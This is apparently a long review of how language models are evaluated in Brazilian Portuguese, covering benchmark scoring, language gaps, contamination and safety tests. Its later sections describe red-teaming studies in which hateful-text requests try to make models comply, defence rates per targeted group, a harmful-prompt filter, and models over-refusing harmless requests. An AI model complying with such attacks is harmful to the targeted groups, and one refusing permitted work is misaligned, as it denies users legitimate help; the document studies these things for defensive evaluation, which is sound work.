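A test's scoring method is a better predictor of whether it tracks training than its origin is. All ten tests that failed, including the translated TruthfulQA, require the model to write out an answer. CALAME-PT and LAMBADA only require it to continue a passage by one word, which is what pretraining teaches it to do. ARC and HellaSwag require no writing because they use likelihood scoring, in which the testing software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, corrects for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice.

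Suppose a test asks for the capital of the state of Rio Grande do Sul and offers Porto Alegre and Curitiba as options. A small model might write, "It is a city in the south of Brazil", which is true of both and counts as wrong. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to each option, so if the same model gives "Porto Alegre" 3% and "Curitiba" 1%, its answer counts as correct. The model has learned something about the capital, but not enough to write a usable answer.

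This partly explains a result that puzzled Corrêa and colleagues in 2024. Scores on ENEM, BLUEX and the bar exam stayed flat during training, while scores on ARC and HellaSwag, which are also multiple choice, rose. They considered that the exams might need a larger model, perhaps with seven billion parameters, but thought that this would not account for the difference.

The researchers suspected that good results on the tests that did not track training came from luck or from "overfitting to the style of evaluation", meaning that a model had seen so many similar questions in training that it had learned the format of the test. Three seven-billion-parameter models from the Llama family did much better on the Brazilian exams than the Tucano models. Since Llama's training data are not public, the researchers could not check whether they included such questions.

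### Measuring the signal in a test

Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, returned to the problem using a model with much more training. SmolLM3-3B, a multilingual model from Hugging Face with three billion parameters, was trained on 11.5 trillion tokens, a small part of them Portuguese. Its developers published checkpoints from the whole run. Corrêa and colleagues ran Garcia's nine tests on these checkpoints and calculated three measures for each test.

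The mean absolute change is the average difference between one checkpoint's score and the next, whether up or down. Spearman's correlation shows how consistently the score rises as training continues. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the average score over all checkpoints divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

Three invented tests show how the measures behave:

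| Invented test | Scores at four checkpoints | Mean change | SNR | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Flat | 44, 46, 46, 44 | 1.3 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 40, 70, 30, 60 | 33.3 | 3.2 | 0 |

The flat test has by far the highest SNR, although it contains no information about training. The steadily rising test's SNR is almost as low as the erratic test's, because this formula counts improvement as noise. SNR is therefore useful only together with Spearman's correlation, which identifies the rising test.

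The table shows SmolLM3-3B's results on Garcia's suite. The second column gives the number of tokens the model had processed when its score first reached five points above the random-guessing baseline.

| Test | Tokens needed (billions) | Mean change (points) | SNR | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM | 755 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| BLUEX | 755 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 0.86 |
| OAB | 1,038 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
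| ASSIN2 STS | – | 8.5 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| ASSIN2 RTE | 188 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 0.61 |
| HateBR | 94 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 0.29 |
| PT Hate Speech | 94 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| FAQUAD NLI | 94 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.03 |
| TweetSentBR | 188 | 7.1 | 7.5 | −0.08 |

The three exams, which had looked almost useless in the Tucano models, tracked training well in SmolLM3, but only with far more training. The largest Tucano model stopped at 515 billion tokens, fewer than SmolLM3 needed to score clearly above chance on any of the exams. The token counts are not directly comparable, because Tucano's tokens were nearly all Portuguese and SmolLM3's were not.

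Corrêa and colleagues describe ASSIN2 RTE, FAQUAD NLI, HateBR and TweetSentBR as extremely volatile, which fits all of them except FAQUAD NLI. The score on ASSIN2 RTE moved by an average of 12.7 points from one checkpoint to the next, so a model could gain or lose that much depending on when its developers stopped training. The score on FAQUAD NLI was flat, moving about as little as the score on BLUEX. FAQUAD NLI also has the highest SNR of the nine tests, but its score had almost no relation to training.

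A single good score can mislead, as the second column shows. SmolLM3 passed the threshold on HateBR and FAQUAD NLI within its first 94 billion training tokens, much earlier than on the exams, but further training did not reliably raise either score.

### Overfitting, luck or too little training

The results support the suspicion that luck explains the changes in score on the tests where scores fluctuate. For the exams, the results favour a simpler explanation, that the Tucano models had not learned enough to do better than guessing.

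They do not rule out overfitting. SmolLM3 may have seen more multiple-choice questions as its training went on, so its exam scores may have risen partly because it had become used to the format. Corrêa and colleagues use this effect in their new Tucano 2 models. They had language models write 9.3 billion tokens of Portuguese training text and included many multiple-choice questions, because earlier work had found that such practice helps on similar tests. They also removed texts that overlapped with the test questions.

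The results of two small models are evidence against overfitting as the main explanation. Tucano2-0.6B-Base was trained from scratch on 408 billion tokens, with this synthetic text repeated several times, but it still scored almost exactly at chance on a group of tests that includes the three exams. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model of about the same size from a series trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, scored well above chance. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the Tucano model's low score, and practice with the format was not enough to raise it. Qwen3's training data are not public, though, so its score may include some overfitting too.

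A token count is also an incomplete measure of training because the kind of text matters. Corrêa and colleagues trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on 46 billion tokens each. The model trained on ordinary web text scored 25.6% on ARC, about the same as guessing. The model trained on educational web text scored 32.8%, and one trained on an equal mix of educational and synthetic text scored 34.4%. The largest of the original Tucano models scored only 30.4% with eleven times as many tokens. A flat score can therefore mean that the model learned little about the subject from its training text, even if the test is sound.

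### An easy set and a hard set

Corrêa and colleagues used two forms of likelihood scoring to get tests that work earlier in training. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. In the cloze form, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the software compares how probable each one is as a continuation of the text. Cloze tests usually show progress earlier than multiple-choice tests.

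From the tests in both suites, the researchers chose ten and divided them into an easy set, for models early in training, and a hard set:

| Test | Set | Tokens needed (billions) | SNR | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALAME-PT | Easy | First checkpoint | 41.8 | 0.62 |
| LAMBADA | Easy | First checkpoint | 19.6 | 0.58 |
| Global PIQA (physical common sense) | Easy | 94 | 23.1 | 0.58 |
| HellaSwag | Easy | 94 | 26.2 | 0.94 |
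| ARC | Easy | 188 | 11.8 | 0.93 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | Hard | 660 | 4.8 | 0.95 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | Hard | 755 | 6.9 | 0.92 |
| ENEM | Hard | 755 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| BLUEX | Hard | 755 | 6.0 | 0.86 |
| OAB | Hard | 1,038 | 8.2 | 0.81 |

Belebele and MMLU use likelihood scoring, while the three exams require written answers. But MMLU showed progress only after the same number of tokens as ENEM and BLUEX, so written answers cannot be the only reason the exams showed progress so late. The questions are also hard. Scoring ENEM both ways would show how much each factor contributes.

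Likelihood scoring did not improve every test. A likelihood version of the ASSIN2 entailment test gave steadier scores, but not more informative ones. The average change between checkpoints fell from 12.7 to 3.5 points, while Spearman's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.18.

CALAME-PT and LAMBADA were among the tests that best tracked progress in the Tucano models, but they tracked SmolLM3's training less closely than the exams did. A model probably learns early to guess the last word of a passage, so further training changes the score little. A test that works for a small model can therefore be a poor choice for one with twenty times as much training, and vice versa.

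#### The Normalized Preferred Metric

The ten tests have different scores for random guessing, so a plain average would be misleading. A score of 50% is worthless on Global PIQA, which has two options per question, and fairly good on CALAME-PT, where a random word is almost never right. Corrêa and colleagues therefore use the Normalized Preferred Metric (NPM), which the developers of the Brazilian model Sabiá had introduced in 2023:

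$$\mathrm{NPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 100\times\frac{s_i - c_i}{m_i - c_i}$$

Here N is the number of tests, s_i is the model's score on test i, c_i is the score for random guessing and m_i is the highest possible score. An NPM of 0 means that the model does no better than chance on average, and 100 means that it answers everything correctly. For the largest of the original Tucano models, the easy set gives:

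| Test | Score (%) | Random guessing (%) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 30.4 | 25 | 7.2 |
| CALAME-PT | 50.3 | 0 | 50.3 |
| Global PIQA | 73.0 | 50 | 46.0 |
| HellaSwag | 48.8 | 25 | 31.7 |
| LAMBADA | 32.4 | 0 | 32.4 |

The normalised ARC score, for example, is 100 × (30.4 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 7.2. The five normalised scores average 33.5, close to the published 33.55. The raw scores average 47.0.

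The raw scores also depend on the set-up. In 2024, the same model scored 59.1% on CALAME-PT with no solved examples in the prompt. In 2026, it scored 50.3% with five examples and likelihood scoring. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and test.

A drawback of normalisation is that each point above chance on Global PIQA counts double, because random guessing scores 50%. In the experiment with different kinds of text, the model trained on a mix of educational and synthetic text did at least as well on four of the five tests as the model trained on educational text alone. It still had the lower NPM (37.5 against 39.3), because it scored 75% on Global PIQA and the other model scored 82%. The published Global PIQA scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that the Portuguese version has only about 100 questions and that a difference of seven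 questions outweighed the other four tests.

#### Opposite rankings on the two sets

The choice of set can reverse a ranking. These are the NPM scores of some small models:

| Model | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Tucano2-0.6B-Base | 40.3 | 1.0 |
| Curió-1.1B | 39.2 | −0.7 |
| Tucano, 2.4B | 33.6 | 2.2 |
| GlorIA-1.3B | 27.3 | −15.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.7 | 21.1 |

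The four models whose developers concentrated on Portuguese lead on the easy set, which mostly tests how well a model continues Portuguese text, while the two multilingual Qwen models lead on the hard set, which mostly tests academic knowledge. Calling one of these models "better at Portuguese" therefore means little without naming the kind of test.

GlorIA's negative score is an example of how written answers can distort a result. A model that never gave a usable answer on the three exams, and guessed on Belebele and MMLU, would have an NPM of −17.5 on the hard set. GlorIA's score is close to that. It probably failed to name an option on many of the exam questions, so its score is a poor measure of its knowledge of Brazilian law or history.

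For their larger models, Corrêa and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen3 on Portuguese text. *Building Tucano 2* (2026), their account for a general audience, reports an overall score of 59.21 for the largest of these models and 57.86 for Qwen3-4B-Base. If the overall score is the average of all ten tests, seven questions on a 100-question Global PIQA could account for the difference.

### How Tucano's alignment was judged

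Corrêa and colleagues also gave the two larger original models alignment training, first with SFT and then with DPO. For SFT, they used about 680,000 conversations machine-translated into Portuguese. Conversations with GPT-4 made up 83% of these, mathematics problems 9.5%, and exchanges between users and other chat models 7.5%. For DPO, they used 35,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a less preferred answer.

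The researchers tested the result on Google Translate's Portuguese versions of 805 prompts from Alpaca, an English collection of instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with reference answers from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. The win rates correct for answer length.

| Model | Wins out of 805 | Corrected win rate (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 257 | 21.1 | 1,609 |
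| Tucano 2.4B Instruct | 151 | 13.0 | 1,843 |
| Tucano 1.1B Instruct | 124 | 8.8 | 1,667 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 99 | 7.2 | 1,429 |
| Sabiá-7b | 1 | 0.08 | 5,011 |
| Gervásio-7b | 1 | 0.03 | 5,740 |

Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Tucano models beat the much larger Sabiá-7b and Gervásio-7b. Those two models were easy to beat, since each won only one comparison. Their answers were about three times as long as Tucano's, which suggests that they often failed to stop when they should have. Sabiá-7b had received extra training on Portuguese web text, which does not teach a model to hold a conversation. The comparison with Llama 3.2 1B is more informative, but the smaller Tucano model's lead is near the limit of what chance could produce.

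This test measures how highly GPT-4 Turbo rates a model's answers to translated English requests. Most of the training conversations came from GPT-4, so GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured a familiar style. The models also learned from translated text, and the test compared them with an English-language model's answers to translated prompts, so awkward Portuguese may have done little to lower their scores. The study reports no ratings by Brazilian readers.

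The alignment training also lowered the models' scores on some of the benchmarks. Gervásio-7b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, did considerably worse than the original on nearly all the tests. Noise could explain a drop of a few points on ASSIN2 RTE or HateBR, because these scores can differ by more than that between two checkpoints of the same training run, but it is unlikely to explain a drop on almost every test. Even a real drop does not necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge, because a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points on a test that expects a single word.

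The follow-up has better tests of instruction following. For IFEval-PT, Corrêa and colleagues translated 300 prompts by hand, which include instructions such as writing at least six paragraphs and putting the title in capitals. A program can check whether a model has complied, so the test needs no judge model. Its two scores are the share of instructions a model follows and the share of prompts on which it follows every instruction. A second new test, GSM8K-PT, has 1,295 translated mathematics problems with numerical answers.

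Corrêa and colleagues (2024) define alignment as making a model follow people's instructions and intentions while minimising the harm it can cause. IFEval-PT, GSM8K-PT and their chat test cover only instructions and ordinary tasks. HateBR and PT Hate Speech come closest to covering harm, but they test whether a model can label offensive text, not whether it refuses to write it. A model could do well on both and still write hate speech on request. HateBR's scores are also too erratic to show whether a model's labelling has improved.

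Researchers would have to check a Portuguese safety test on checkpoints from alignment training, because more pretraining need not make a model refuse more often and may even make its harmful answers more usable. During alignment training, the attack success rate should fall while the model continues to answer harmless requests. The checkpoints would also show how much the rate changes from one to the next. The RefusEU experiments reported only the final result of each training run, so it is unclear how different their Portuguese results would have been if the researchers had stopped a little earlier or later.

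## Model performance in English and in Brazilian Portuguese

To find out whether a model does worse in Portuguese than in English, researchers have to give it the same tasks in both languages and keep the rest of the test the same. Scores on a Portuguese test alone don't show this, even if they rise reliably with training.

### The same tasks in two languages

Almeida, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *PoETa v2*, ran 27 models on Portuguese tests. The full set has 44 tasks, of which 12 originated in Portuguese and 32 are translations from English. Some of the translated tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large English collection of reasoning and language problems, and for these the researchers also ran the English originals. Each model therefore faced the same problems in both languages, and only the wording changed. These are some of the results, again as NPM scores, where 0 is random guessing:

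| Model | Portuguese | English | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 14.0 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.3 | 29.7 | 0.4 |
| Falcon 3 1B | 20.5 | 31.0 | 10.5 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 60.4 | 62.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 63.5 | 62.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56.6 | 57.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 64.7 | 74.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 72.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 2.0 |
| Sabiá 3 | 62.8 | 59.4 | −3.4 |

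Almeida and colleagues report an average difference of 3.5 points. Of the 27 models, 23 did better in English.

They also report that the gap narrows as models grow, from 5.1 points below 5 billion parameters to 4.3 points at 7 to 8 billion and 3.8 points at 10 billion or more. Averages calculated from the individual scores also narrow, from about 5.1 to 3.3 and 3.0 points for the same groups. But size is a poor guide to any particular model's gap. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the English lead ranges from −3.7 to 13.3 points.

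On these tasks, Qwen 3 14B scored slightly higher in Portuguese than Qwen 2.5 14B (64.7 against 63.5) and much higher in English (74.2 against 62.0). The gap between the languages grew by 11 points because English improved more, not because Portuguese got worse. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the mix of languages in Qwen's training data, or from the presence of the English test questions in that data.

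#### Further training in Portuguese

Three of the models are existing models that received additional pretraining on Portuguese text. Comparing each with the model it started from keeps the architecture and earlier training constant. Each cell shows the score before and after the additional pretraining.

| Models | Portuguese tokens added (billions) | All Portuguese tasks | BIG-Bench, Portuguese | BIG-Bench, English |
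|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B to Sabiá 7B | 10 | 19.9 / 32.4 | 14.0 / 26.3 | 27.3 / 28.3 |
| Llama 2 7B to Curió 7B | 100 | 29.5 / 34.8 | 29.3 / 30.9 | 29.7 / 27.2 |
| TinyLlama to Curió 1.1B | 100–150 | 10.2 / 14.7 | 5.6 / 12.9 | 15.2 / 18.2 |

Sabiá 7B improved the most with the least additional text. The model it was built from scored half as well in Portuguese as in English, and an extra 1% of training nearly closed that gap without lowering the English score.

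Curió 7B ended up scoring higher in Portuguese than in English, but more than half of the shift in the gap between the two came from a fall in its English score. It also lost two to three points on Portuguese tasks in mathematics and programming. On tasks about Brazil, it gained 10.9 points and Sabiá 7B gained 19.4, while the smaller Curió 1.1B lost 1.8.

Four of the five authors work at Maritaca AI, the Brazilian company that makes the Sabiá models, and three of the five also created Curió. The benchmark is public, so others can check the scores.

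All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic's strongest current model shows almost no gap on translated exams.

### Brazilian medical cases in Portuguese and English

*Beyond English Benchmarks* (Souza, Melo and colleagues, 2026) compares how models perform in English and Brazilian Portuguese. Its test, ClinicalBr, consists of 2,892 case reports from 28 medical journals in the Brazilian collection of SciELO, an open-access library. Each case has a Portuguese and an English version, so the patient and the difficulty of the case stay the same.

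Four models worked on the cases: Google's medical model MedGemma-27B, a newer Maritaca AI model called Sabiá-4, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The four tasks were to name the diagnosis, list possible diagnoses, recommend medical tests and plan the treatment. A judge model marked each diagnosis as right or wrong. For the lists of possible diagnoses and tests, software matched the entries to a medical vocabulary and computed an F1 score. Judge models rated the treatment plans. Each cell shows the Portuguese score, then the English score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

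| Task | MedGemma-27B | Sabiá-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the diagnosis | 40.1 / 52.3 | 43.4 / 54.1 | 54.1 / 61.5 | 55.8 / 63.9 |
| List possible diagnoses | 20.5 / 22.9 | 21.8 / 21.4 | 26.7 / 25.0 | 24.3 / 23.8 |
| Recommend tests | 3.9 / 2.7 | 4.4 / 3.2 | 5.3 / 4.0 | 1.9 / 1.5 |
| Plan the treatment | 80.7 / 78.0 | 82.2 / 80.8 | 83.6 / 81.4 | 83.7 / 82.1 |

The models scored 7.5 to 12.1 points higher in English at naming the diagnosis, a far larger gap than chance would produce with 2,135 cases. They did not do consistently better in English on the other tasks. When listing possible diagnoses, MedGemma did better in English, DeepSeek-R1 did better in Portuguese, and the other two models showed no clear difference.

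The paper's table and text contradict each other on recommending medical tests. The table shows slightly higher scores in Portuguese, but the text reports higher scores in English for three of the four models, such as Sabiá-4, with 8.8 in English and 7.6 in Portuguese. All the scores are very low, partly because the real doctors ordered an average of 6.6 tests per case and Sabiá-4 recommended 19.1. A reasonable test also counts as wrong if the doctors did not order it.

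#### Whether English helps recall or the grading differs

Souza and colleagues conclude that English helps a model retrieve a single medical fact, because most medical text is in English, but makes little difference to reasoning. The advantage of English over Portuguese was larger for MedGemma and Sabiá-4 than for the two reasoning models, which fits this explanation. But these two were also the least accurate models, and Sabiá-4 did much better in English despite its additional training on Portuguese text.

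The researchers also graded the two tasks differently. They used three judge models for treatment plans, and the Portuguese lead came from only one of them, a Qwen model. The English lead in diagnosis depends on a single judge, gpt-oss-120b, and the main text doesn't report that doctors checked its verdicts. If this judge grades Portuguese answers more strictly, some of the English lead is also an artefact of the grading.

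The lists of possible diagnoses are another reason for doubt. The matching software found the correct diagnosis among five suggestions from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in about 45% of cases in both languages, but the judge accepted 54% to 64% of their single answers. Five suggestions should contain the correct diagnosis at least as often as a single answer does, so the software must have missed many correct suggestions. The contrast between "retrieval" and "reasoning" is therefore partly due to the different grading methods.

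The original language of the cases may also affect the comparison. Some of the journals publish in English, so the Portuguese versions of their cases are presumably translations. The main text does not explain how the researchers produced the second version of each case. A model trained on the original English articles would have an advantage in English.

Souza and colleagues looked for memorised cases by comparing accuracy across publication years from 2015 to 2024, and found it uniform. This is weak evidence against memorisation because, by their own account, the models' training data covered all those years, and memorising cases from every year could also produce uniform accuracy.

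#### Tropical diseases

The researchers found no sign that diseases common in Brazil were harder for the models, though they had expected this because English medical text covers them less. On the 219 cases tagged as tropical, o3-mini's accuracy in Portuguese was 60.6%, compared with 55.8% on all cases, and Sabiá-4's was 51.3%, compared with 43.4%. In English, too, all four models did at least as well on the tropical cases as on all cases.

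It is less certain that these cases are easier. With 219 cases, the margin of error is almost seven points either way, which is larger than most of the differences. The researchers classed only 124 of the cases as endemic to Brazil, and the most common disease was tuberculosis, with 71 cases. Tuberculosis occurs worldwide and appears often in English medical writing, so the result is weak evidence of how models perform on rarer Brazilian diseases. Infections may also be easier to name when the test results in the case point to a particular organism.

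The average does not hold for every case. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly attributed a set of neurological symptoms to chikungunya in Portuguese but attributed them to a different virus in English. The researchers had meant to remove reports on more than one patient, but this example describes several, with an average age of 59.

### Why a single figure for the language gap misleads

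Across its four results in ClinicalBr, DeepSeek-R1 scores an average of about 0.6 points higher in English than in Portuguese. If the judge graded correctly, this average alone is misleading, because a clinic that used the model to name diagnoses could expect about seven more correct answers per hundred cases in English.

A gap of the same number of points is also a larger share of the score in some tasks than in others. MedGemma scored 1.2 points lower in English than in Portuguese for medical tests, which is almost a third of its Portuguese score, and 2.7 points lower for treatment, which is about 3%.

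The gap can change direction within one family of models. Sabiá-3 scored 3.4 points higher in Portuguese than in English on the BIG-Bench tasks, while Sabiá-4 scored 10.7 points higher in English at naming diagnoses. The reversal may be due to changes between the two versions or to the tasks, which have little in common. A figure for the gap is therefore useful only when reported with the task, the model, the source of the questions and the grading method.

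### Entrance exams and proverbs

Tests based on Brazilian exams and sayings cover knowledge that translated tests leave out. The studies below tested models only in Portuguese, so they show how well models handle local material but not how their performance differs between Portuguese and English.

Godoy (2025), in *Alvorada-Bench*, collected 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five university entrance exams, leaving out any that needed a picture. Twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek answered them in August 2025. Their average accuracy was:

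| Exam | Questions | Years | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM (national school-leaving exam) | 1,629 | 2010–2024 | 86.2 |
| UNICAMP (University of Campinas) | 716 | 2011–2025 | 86.1 |
| FUVEST (University of São Paulo) | 1,303 | 1981–2025 | 82.1 |
| ITA (aeronautical engineering) | 720 | 2008–2024 | 68.1 |
| IME (military engineering) | 147 | 2017–2023 | 61.4 |

Scores on ENEM and IME differ by almost 25 points, even though both exams were given in Portuguese. That is twice the largest gap between languages in ClinicalBr. Subject matter explains most of the difference. The models averaged 93.9% in the human sciences, which include Brazilian history, and 62.7% in mathematics.

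The best model, OpenAI's o3 Pro, scored 94.6% overall, and the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, scored 60.5%. On the 2024 ENEM, all twenty models beat the average student in every area, except that GPT-4.1 Nano did worse in mathematics. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores describe what models could do in mid-2025, not what current ones can do.

#### Exam questions in the training data

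Brazilian exams and their answer keys are public, so they may have been part of the models' training text. This problem is called contamination. A contaminated score mixes memory with skill. If a model has memorised a share k of the questions and can solve a share a of the others, its measured score is

$$m = k + (1-k)\,a$$

A model that has memorised 30% of an exam and can solve 80% of the rest scores 86%, but it would score only 80% on a new exam. Godoy therefore describes the scores as upper bounds. The ITA and IME exams are public too, so public answers alone do not guarantee a high score. However, students probably copy and discuss ENEM questions online far more often than ITA or IME questions.

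Contamination can also distort a comparison between languages by favoring the test's original language. A model that has seen ENEM in Portuguese would do better on the original than on an English translation. With BIG-Bench, the advantage would go to English, which is one of the explanations Almeida and colleagues offer for Qwen 3's results.

One remedy is to use only exams held after the model's training data end. Another is to search the training data for the test questions, which requires access to the data. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) did this for a small Brazilian model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. They looked for 13-word sequences that appeared both in 15,026 test items and in about 294,000 examples used to teach the model to follow instructions.

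Such a search misses reworded or translated questions, and this one did not cover the model's pretraining text. The researchers also corrected their documentation, which had wrongly listed a training set containing questions from ENEM and HateBR.

#### Brazilian proverbs

*BRoverbs* (Almeida, Bonás and Santos, 2025) tests models on knowledge that schools do not teach. The researchers collected 193 proverbs, had GPT-4 write three short stories to illustrate each one, and checked the stories by hand. A model then had to choose, from five options, the story that fits a given proverb or the proverb that fits a given story.

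| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97 |
| Sabiá-3 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49 |
| Sabiá 7B | 28 |
| Curió 1.1B | 20 |
| Tucano 2.4B | 19 |

Random guessing would score 20%. Tucano was trained on about 500 billion tokens of Portuguese and Curió 1.1B on about 150 billion, and neither scored above chance. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a general model of similar size trained on 18 trillion tokens, scored much higher. As with the exams in Tucano's own tests, a small model's chance-level score does not show that the material was missing from its training data.

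High scores have a similar limitation. Some of the proverbs, such as those about judging a book by its cover and all roads leading to Rome, also exist in English. A model could also match an unfamiliar saying to a story by reasoning about its meaning.

The researchers re-examined every question that at least one of four commercial models got wrong, about 12% of the total, and changed about a third of those. They did this to remove questions with two right answers, but it may also have raised the four models' scores by up to about four points. Two of the four are Sabiá models. Two of the three authors work at Maritaca AI, which supplied the computing power.

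### Protection of different groups of people

A model that knows Brazilian proverbs may still comply with harmful requests in Portuguese. In RefusEU, few answers in Portuguese were harmful after training on English refusals, but a low average can hide weak protection for particular groups of people.

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested 14 models on MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 requests that try to make a model write hateful text about one of 16 groups. Twelve of the models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, in four size classes from about 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other two were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The score is the defence rate, the share of requests that a model refuses or answers safely (100% minus the attack success rate).

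Within a single model, the defence rate differed by up to 42% depending on the group. The dataset has about 2,000 requests per group and language, so a rate would rarely vary by more than two or three points by chance. In Portuguese, the models protected Black and LGBTQIA+ people best and disabled and elderly people worst. Larger models were safer on average, but their defence rates varied more between groups. Brito and colleagues conclude that alignment training teaches models to protect particular groups rather than to recognise hatred in general.

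However, the requests about each group come from different hateful texts. Some of these texts may be more extreme or easier to recognise than others, which may explain part of the difference between groups. A stricter test would change only the name of the group in each request.

The comparison between languages is looser still, because the English and Portuguese requests are not translations of each other. The researchers built 25,981 requests from an English collection of hate speech and 17,980 from a Portuguese one, since an insult in one language may mean nothing in the other. This makes the requests more realistic in each language, but the comparison lacks the control that PoETa v2 and ClinicalBr have.

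The groups covered also differ between the two languages. Six appear in both: Black people, Jewish people, Muslims, Native peoples, women and LGBTQIA+ people. Seven others, including Mexicans and Asians, appear only in English. Disabled people as a single group, immigrants and elderly people appear only in Portuguese.

Testing different groups in each language can by itself produce a language gap. If a model defended the six shared groups at a rate of 80% in both languages, the seven English-only groups at 70% and the three Portuguese-only groups at 50%, it would average 74.6% in English and 70.0% in Portuguese. So the order of the shared groups within each language is more informative than the averages. Brito and colleagues report that the unequal protection persists in both languages.

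They also trained a model of about one billion parameters with DPO on examples from the dataset. It became much better at defending groups and resisting kinds of attack that were not in its training. So a refusal learned for one group can carry over to another, much as English refusals carry over to Portuguese. But a model that had only become more reluctant to discuss any of these groups would show the same improvement.

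### Curupira: a Portuguese filter for harmful prompts

Developers can also put a filter in front of the chat model instead of changing it. Sousa, Cruz-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *CURUPIRA*, built such a filter, called a guard model, for Brazilian Portuguese.

The researchers took four categories of harm from Google's ShieldGemma filter: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They then generated 17,513 Portuguese examples, including Brazilian slang, with a balance of safe and unsafe content. They used 80% of these for supervised fine-tuning and split the rest between validation and testing. The table compares average macro F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

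| Size class | Curupira | Qwen3Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 billion | 0.81 | 0.74 | – |

The smallest Curupira scored slightly higher than the largest Qwen3Guard, so a small local filter may be enough for many uses. But the averages combine public datasets with test examples that the researchers generated in the same way as the training data. If each of the four synthetic categories and six public datasets has equal weight, an average lead of 6 points could come from a lead of 15 points on the synthetic categories and none on the public datasets.

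Sousa and colleagues also report gains on several public Portuguese datasets, but the largest gains were in the synthetic categories. On one public Portuguese collection, the smallest Curupira did worse than the model it was compared with.

The public Portuguese datasets consist mostly of social media posts. A filter that detects insulting posts may miss a polite request for dangerous instructions, so the scores do not measure how often Curupira would stop harmful requests to a chatbot.

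The researchers checked for losses in only one other language, English, using real messages to a chatbot. They call the loss limited but give no figure in the text. It is unknown how the filter performs in Spanish or in messages that mix languages. The researchers name the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. They all work at SoberanIA, the Brazilian initiative that developed Curupira.

### Safety training for a model built in Brazil

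Manacá-1B, the model that Menezes and colleagues checked for contamination, has 1.7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch for Brazilian Portuguese. They tried three times to use DPO to make it refuse harmful requests. In contrast with the DPO results for Llama, the model continued to comply each time.

In one attempt, the model scored perfectly on the training measure, but its own answers did not change. This can happen when the model would almost never write the answers in the training pairs, which is why CroCo uses the model's own answers. For example, if training raises the probability of a refusal from one in a billion to one in a million, the loss falls, but users will still almost never see the refusal.

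Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples did work. The researchers tested the final version and four other Portuguese models, three of them from the Tucano family, on the same 218 harmful requests. The 95% interval for the final version's safety score starts at 94.1%, above the upper end of every other model's interval. The model's developers ran the study, and they did not include an English comparison.

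These results fit the suspicion that DPO in the RefusEU experiments partly restored refusals that Meta had already trained into Llama, since Manacá had no earlier refusal training. But Manacá also differs in size and preference data, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Menezes and colleagues also varied how much ordinary instruction data they mixed with the safety examples, from 10% to 60%, to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. Adding more ordinary data did not steadily reduce these refusals, and the researchers identify 40% to 50% as the turning point.

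The researchers also found that their judge model refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese chat test. The software had silently dropped those questions, so the safety averages in eight of the project's earlier reports were based on fewer questions than readers would have assumed.
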